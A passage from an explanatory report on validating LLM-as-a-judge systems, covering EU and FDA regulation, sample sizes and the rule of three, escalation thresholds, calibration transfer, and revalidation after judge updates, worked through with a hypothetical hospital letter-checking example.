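AI in a medical device is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. The Act makes an exception for some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people.

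On this reading, an LLM judge that scores loan applicants or grades law students for their school would probably be high-risk. The Visa study's judges would not fall under the credit category, because they scored descriptions of merchant types rather than individual people. An LLM judge that a law firm uses to check its own drafts would fall outside the court category, because the firm is not a court. One that only confirms whether a court filing is complete might qualify for the exception, though its developer would have to justify that.

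A judge used only to test a high-risk system is a less direct case because it does not itself assess the applicant or patient. The system's developer must still test and document the system, however, and if the evidence consists mainly of a judge's scores, any flaws in the judge make that evidence less reliable.

The Act requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life, as well as transparency and effective human oversight. Dussert argues from this that a single audit is not enough. That is a fair reading of the requirement for a "continuous iterative process", but the Act does not require the use of LLM judges. An organisation could also monitor a system by having experts regularly review a sample of its decisions.

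These obligations were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May to delay some of them, and Dussert gives the new date as 2 December 2027. As of the end of May, the delay still needed formal adoption. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the original Act set a later date of 2 August 2027, which the European Commission proposed moving to August 2028. The Commission was also consulting on how to decide which systems are high-risk, so an organisation with a borderline system should check the final guidelines and the amended Act.

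### US medical software that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, depending on its intended use. A judge that only helps researchers compare summaries is unlikely to qualify, but one that decides which medication alerts a doctor sees might. None of the 49 studies in Chenyu Li and colleagues' review discussed how the FDA would classify its judge, how it could be approved or who would be liable for its errors.

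AI devices are difficult to regulate because their makers want to keep improving them, and a significant change normally requires a new FDA review. To avoid repeated reviews, a maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

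The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The guidance consists of recommendations, although Chenyu Li and colleagues write that it mandates ongoing evaluation. Makers do not have to submit a plan, but once the FDA has authorised one, they have to follow it.

An LLM judge could serve as a testing tool in such a plan. For example, a company that makes software for summarising patient records might propose to update its model every few months and release each version only if a judge finds no increase in errors. The safety of every update would depend on the judge, so the company would need to show that the judge catches serious errors, even when the new model makes different mistakes from the old one.

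If the judge is built into the product, for example to block faulty summaries, replacing the judge's model is a change to the device. The company would have to include that change in the plan or assess whether the change needs a new application. This could be difficult if the judge runs on another company's service, because the supplier might update or withdraw the model. A fixed version of an open-weight model would avoid that problem, but the company would still have to check that the judge's assessments reflect current medical practice.

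## How to validate a judge for one particular use

An organisation that wants to use an LLM judge should first measure the judge's errors on its own texts, using its own experts. Published studies can help it choose which judges to test, but they cannot supply those error rates. When the faults the judge must catch are rare, the hardest part is finding enough texts that contain them. The organisation needs about 300 faulty texts to show that a judge misses fewer than 1% of them, even if the judge catches all 300.

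### The argument for local validation

The argument has three premises:

1. A judge's error rates vary with the task, criterion, format, language and model version.
2. Rare errors cause most of the harm.
3. Correcting for a judge's errors requires error rates measured on similar cases.

There is strong evidence that judges' error rates vary. In the German hospital audit, no set-up was reliable in all three formats. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models with five prompt designs on tasks such as detecting harmful advice, and found that the best prompt depended heavily on the model. When Yang and colleagues compared judges on four datasets, three different models ranked first on at least one. There is less evidence on whether error rates vary by language, because studies rarely give a judge the same texts in two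 languages.

Rare errors cause most of the harm in a filter for patients' letters, but a benchmark may suffer more from many small errors that favour one model. Where rare errors matter most, a published score can be misleading because researchers often balance their test sets. Biskupski and Kleber used similar numbers of faulty and acceptable texts, all labelled by one person, and reported F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged texts that are faulty. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 would have an F1 of 0.88 on a balanced set. If only 2% of the texts were faulty, the same judge would have an F1 of 0.19.

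The correction formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which nobody can confirm from unlabelled texts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that a similar limit applies to a judge's confidence. Suppose every answer at two hospitals looks the same to the judge, but a quarter are correct at one hospital and three quarters at the other. Without labels, the judge has to give the same probability of correctness at both, so it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points at one or both.

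The case for local validation is therefore strongest when a judge looks for rare, serious faults. A developer who only wants a rough comparison of two drafts can accept weaker evidence that the judge is reliable.

### Three objections

Experts also disagree with one another, which limits what a validation can prove. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that disagreement on contested questions can itself be informative. But expert disagreement does not explain every error by the judge. On one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, the best judge's kappa with people was 0.75, compared with 0.92 among the people themselves. On another, the best judge's kappa with people was 0.62, compared with 0.56 among the people. An organisation can tell which case applies to it only by having several experts label the same texts. If those experts cannot agree on what counts as a serious error, it is too early to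 automate the check.

Validation can use up the time the judge was meant to save, depending on the volume. If a clinician needs five minutes per letter, reading 10,000 letters takes 833 hours. Having three clinicians each label 600 letters takes 150 hours, plus the time needed to find suitable letters. One clinician could read 1,000 letters in 83 hours, so validating a judge for that volume would make no sense.

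The number of labels needed also depends on the claim, and bounding a very low miss rate takes more than estimating an overall pass rate. For the pass rate, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels can narrow the 95% interval to less than 10 percentage points if the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of texts. They save labels by starting with about ten texts of each type, then collecting more of whichever type adds most to the uncertainty.

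Newer judges still need validation. They have fewer of the old biases, but an update can also make a judge worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that after one update a judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score. Better judges also need larger tests because their errors are rarer. In a test of 30 faulty letters, a judge that misses 10% of them on average has a 96% chance of missing at least one, but a judge that misses 1% will probably catch all 30.

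### Designing the test

A hypothetical hospital uses an LLM to write 10,000 letters a year explaining test results to patients, and it wants a judge to check them.

The hospital first decides how it will use the judge's verdicts. Letters that the judge passes will go to patients without clinician review, and a clinician will read the ones it flags. This is a high-risk use under MedJUDGE. The hospital defines a serious error as one that could lead a patient to take the wrong medicine, miss treatment or misunderstand a diagnosis. Letters with such an error count as positive, so sensitivity is the share of these letters that the judge flags.

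The raters should be clinicians who are qualified to sign the letters and did not build the system. Two of them label each letter independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. The hospital also keeps the original labels.

The hospital then needs two samples. A random sample shows how common serious errors are and how often the judge raises false alarms, but 1,000 random letters would contain only about 20 faulty ones. The hospital therefore collects a second sample from complaints, incident reports and letters that staff corrected, and adds planted errors of different severity. It cannot collect faulty letters only from those the judge flagged, because that would leave out every faulty letter the judge missed. Planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones, so the hospital reports results for planted and real errors separately. Both samples should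 cover each department, language and major patient group.

Before seeing any results, the hospital writes down the highest miss rate it will accept and how many false alarms its clinicians can handle. It refines the prompt on one set of letters and tests it on another. Thirty-seven models and five prompts make 185 combinations, so the best score will be partly due to luck. Zhang and Yang fixed their prompts and analysis before each stage of their experiment. They chose the cut-offs for their proposed check only after seeing some of the data, so they call those cut-offs a proposal.

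Which biases to test for depends on the format. When the judge reads one letter at a time, order does not matter, but length, layout and tone might. Chehbouni and colleagues describe research in which adding an apology could make a safety judge treat harmful text as harmless. The hospital should put the same error into a blunt letter and a sympathetic one, and change patients' personal details where they make no medical difference. It should also run some letters through the judge several times to see whether the result changes.

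Next, the hospital decides which letters go to a person, including flagged letters and any whose verdict the software cannot read. In Afrin and Shihab's study, up to 21% of one small judge's replies were unreadable. When Yang and colleagues' debate software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer. A similar default at this hospital could release unchecked letters.

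Finally, the hospital logs the exact model version, prompt, settings and threshold, along with each raw reply and whether the software could read it. Without this log, nobody could tell whether a later change came from the judge or the software around it.

### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose 2% of the invented hospital's letters contain a serious error, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. In a year, it would produce these results:

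| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 180 | 1,470 | 1,650 |
| **Judge passes** | 20 | 8,330 | 8,350 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The judge misses 20 of the 200 faulty letters and wrongly flags 1,470 others. About 11% of its flags are right, so a clinician would typically read nine flagged letters to find one serious error.

Overall accuracy is again a poor guide, because this judge classifies 85.1% of the letters correctly, while one that passed every letter would classify 98% correctly.

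If the judge gives a probability that a letter is faulty, the hospital can choose how high it must be before a clinician reads the letter. The threshold follows from the costs:

flag if probability of a serious error × cost of missing it > cost of reading the letter

If the hospital is willing to have staff read up to 100 letters to catch one error, it should flag any letter whose probability of containing an error is above 1/100. A 50% threshold would be right only if it were willing to have them read at most two letters per error caught.

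In practice, the hospital can compare a few settings. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 0.95 and reduces specificity to 0.70:

| Policy | Errors missed | Letters read | Extra letters read per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 200 | 0 | – |
| Judge, original threshold | 20 | 1,650 | 9 |
| Judge, lower threshold | 10 | 3,130 | 148 |
| Clinicians read everything | 0 | 10,000 | 687 |

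These figures assume that clinicians notice every serious error in the letters they read, despite the false alarms. If preventing an error is worth reading 100 letters, the hospital should keep the original threshold. If it is worth reading 300, the lower threshold is better, and if it is worth reading 1,000, clinicians should read every letter. The value placed on preventing an error can therefore rule out using this judge as a filter, however well it agrees with experts.

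### The rule of three

The hospital also needs to know how precise the sensitivity estimate of 0.90 is. If the estimate came from a test in which the judge missed two of 20 faulty letters, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 1% to 32%. The judge might then miss more than 60 of the 200 faulty letters a year instead of 20.

A test with no misses does not show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses among n faulty letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

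(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. With no misses among 30 faulty letters, the miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, the hospital needs about 300 faulty letters with no misses. If the judge misses one, the hospital needs about 475.

Only faulty letters count towards n. At a 2% fault rate, the hospital would have to read about 15,000 random letters to find 300 faulty ones. That is more than it sends in a year, so it needs a separate sample of faulty letters. The rule applies to each group separately. If only 30 of the 300 faulty letters are in Turkish, the limit for Turkish letters is 10%. The rule also assumes the misses are independent. If 50 letters contain the same mistake from one template, they provide little more evidence than a single letter.

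*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, used a judge to label whether an agent had abstained. In a check of 200 responses, people found that about 32%, or about 64, were abstentions, and the judge missed none of them. With so few abstentions, the true miss rate could still have been almost 5%. In a second check of 80 responses, the judge missed one abstention.

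### Escalation and what its guarantees assume

A judge does not have to decide every case. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let a judge decide only when its confidence is above a threshold. Other cases go to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the system abstains. They set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect several hundred cases that people have labelled. Most of their tests used 500.
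2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate. If there are no disagreements, the 95% limit is given by the rule of three.
4. Lower the threshold gradually and stop before the limit exceeds the chosen maximum.

For example, if 200 cases are above the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 10 of them, the observed disagreement rate is 5% and its 95% upper limit is about 8%. The threshold would be acceptable if the maximum allowed rate were 10%.

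With judges from GPT-4's generation and a target of 90% agreement, the method decided 55.7% of comparisons between summaries. It was designed to meet the target at least 90% of the time, and did so in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The judges' own confidence was usually too high. Jung and colleagues got better confidence estimates by having a judge imitate several annotators and averaging the predictions, which cut GPT-4-turbo's average calibration error on one dataset from 22 to 10 percentage points.

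*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tests a method in which an uncertain judge searches the web before it abstains. The tests used small judges and factual questions. With a maximum error rate of 5%, the judges decided between 0% and 21% of cases, depending on the judge and dataset. With a maximum of 20%, they decided between 14% and 100%. An organisation that sets a strict limit may find that people still have to decide most cases.

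These guarantees limit the error rate among the verdicts that the system accepts, not the miss rate. At the invented hospital, a judge that confidently passed every letter would meet a 5% limit while missing all 200 serious errors. A safety filter's threshold should instead be set using only faulty letters, so that the limit applies to the share of them that the filter passes.

The guarantees also assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the judge will assess in use, and that the judge does not change. Badshah and colleagues' proof covers thresholds fixed in advance. Searching many pairs of thresholds for the best one requires a stricter limit, which they report separately. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that when a judge chooses among several answers, higher confidence no longer reliably means less disagreement with people as the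 number of answers grows. The paper therefore splits the choice into separately calibrated stages.

Small changes in the data may do little harm. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds using some chatbots' answers and tested them on others', the method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, many of the pages had changed, but the error rates stayed within the limits. These are only two tests, though, and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which such guarantees failed on shifted data unless someone verified them again.

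Afrin and Shihab tested larger changes by moving confidence corrections between eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and coding. They studied two common corrections, both of which adjust the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), of the judge's stated probability p:

- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T. With T = 2, a stated probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75.
- Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another.

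The table shows how often each correction made eight small judges' probabilities less accurate than leaving them alone, across 448 transfers from one task to another:

| Correction | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 local labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Local labels helped both methods, but they helped Platt scaling much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern. A Platt correction fitted on another task made its probabilities worse on average, while one fitted on 16 local labels improved them. Each task had only 40 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

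A poor correction to a judge's probabilities can change how many answers pass a fixed threshold. In one test, a Platt correction fitted on the other tasks reduced the share of answers above 0.5 from 74% to 37%. The ranking of the answers barely changed, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. Sixteen labels can improve a judge's probabilities, but they are far too few to guarantee a low miss rate.

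### What changes when the judge model changes

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues published a study of what happens when an organisation replaces its judge. They kept the texts and prompts the same and compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

Accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 61.7% with the next size up, and accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena rose less. These were the only statistically significant gains among 18 comparisons of neighbouring models. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 percentage points. Position bias fell as accuracy rose. The smallest Qwen3 model reversed 32% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, while the MiniMax models reversed between 12% and 15%.

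Two judges with similar accuracy may not be interchangeable, because they can make different mistakes. Suppose a new version corrects 30 of the old version's mistakes and makes 30 new ones. Its accuracy is the same, but 60 verdicts have changed. If the new mistakes are missed drug errors and the old ones were false alarms, the new version is more dangerous.

Zhang and Yang looked more closely at how scores change. They gave old and new versions of three open-weight judges the same research proposals to score:

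| Update | Average change, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not statistically significant) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of this turnover is due to chance, because the same version also gives different scores when run twice. Turnover after the updates was 12, 35 and 14 percentage points higher, respectively, than turnover between repeat runs. Gemma's scores changed little on average, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could align it with the old version.

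The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might not have noticed. It did not have this problem when scoring code.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls to the judges before any update, using texts of known quality. It asks three questions in order:

1. Has the judge stopped distinguishing good texts from bad ones? If more than half of its scores are identical, for example, do not use it.
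2. Has the order of the texts changed more than it does between repeat runs? If so, rescore the old texts with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Has only the general level of the scores changed? If so, recalibrate them when more than 10% of texts have crossed the pass mark.

When applied to the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the check indicated that the judge needed recalibration. A larger test confirmed that GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and that the two versions disagreed on whether 33% of texts met the cut-off. Recalibration reduced that disagreement to 19%.

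The check can work with as few as 24 texts if the judge works well, but a safety filter needs more. Even if all 24 were faulty letters and the judge caught every one, it could still miss about 12% of faulty letters in use.

### When to revalidate

An update to the judge does not make the experts' labels out of date. The invented hospital can run its 300 faulty letters and its random sample through the new version without asking clinicians to read them again. Other changes do require new labels:

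| What has changed | What the hospital should do | New expert labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt, settings or software | Rerun the stored letters | No |
| The model or prompt that writes the letters | Test letters from the new system | Yes |
| The departments, patients or languages covered | Add letters from the new group | Yes |
| Medical guidelines | Review the labels that the change affects | Yes |
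| Nothing that the hospital knows of | Rerun a fixed set and sample recent letters regularly | A few |

A change in the system being judged is easy to overlook because the patients and their questions may stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls it a "transport failure" when a calibration no longer fits because the new system writes differently. It recommends having experts rate some of the new system's outputs and checking whether their average rating still matches the calibrated score. If it does not, the developer should recalibrate the judge or stop reporting absolute scores. The judge can still miss serious errors even when the average is correct, so the hospital would also need new faulty letters to test it.

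Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of letters helps show whether an unannounced change is in the judge or in the letters. If its scores on the fixed set move by more than they do between repeat runs, the judge has probably changed. If those scores stay the same while scores on live letters move, the letters have probably changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies this problem, including a case in which only the scoring prompt becomes harsher.

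The hospital should replace some of the stored letters from time to time, because developers who keep adjusting a prompt to the same letters will eventually fit it to them. It also needs to keep checking letters that the judge passed, although small samples will detect only large changes. In the example, about two of every 1,000 passed letters contain a serious error, and that would rise only to about seven if the miss rate tripled to 30%. The hospital therefore also has to trace complaints and incident reports back to the judge's verdicts, which requires keeping the logs.
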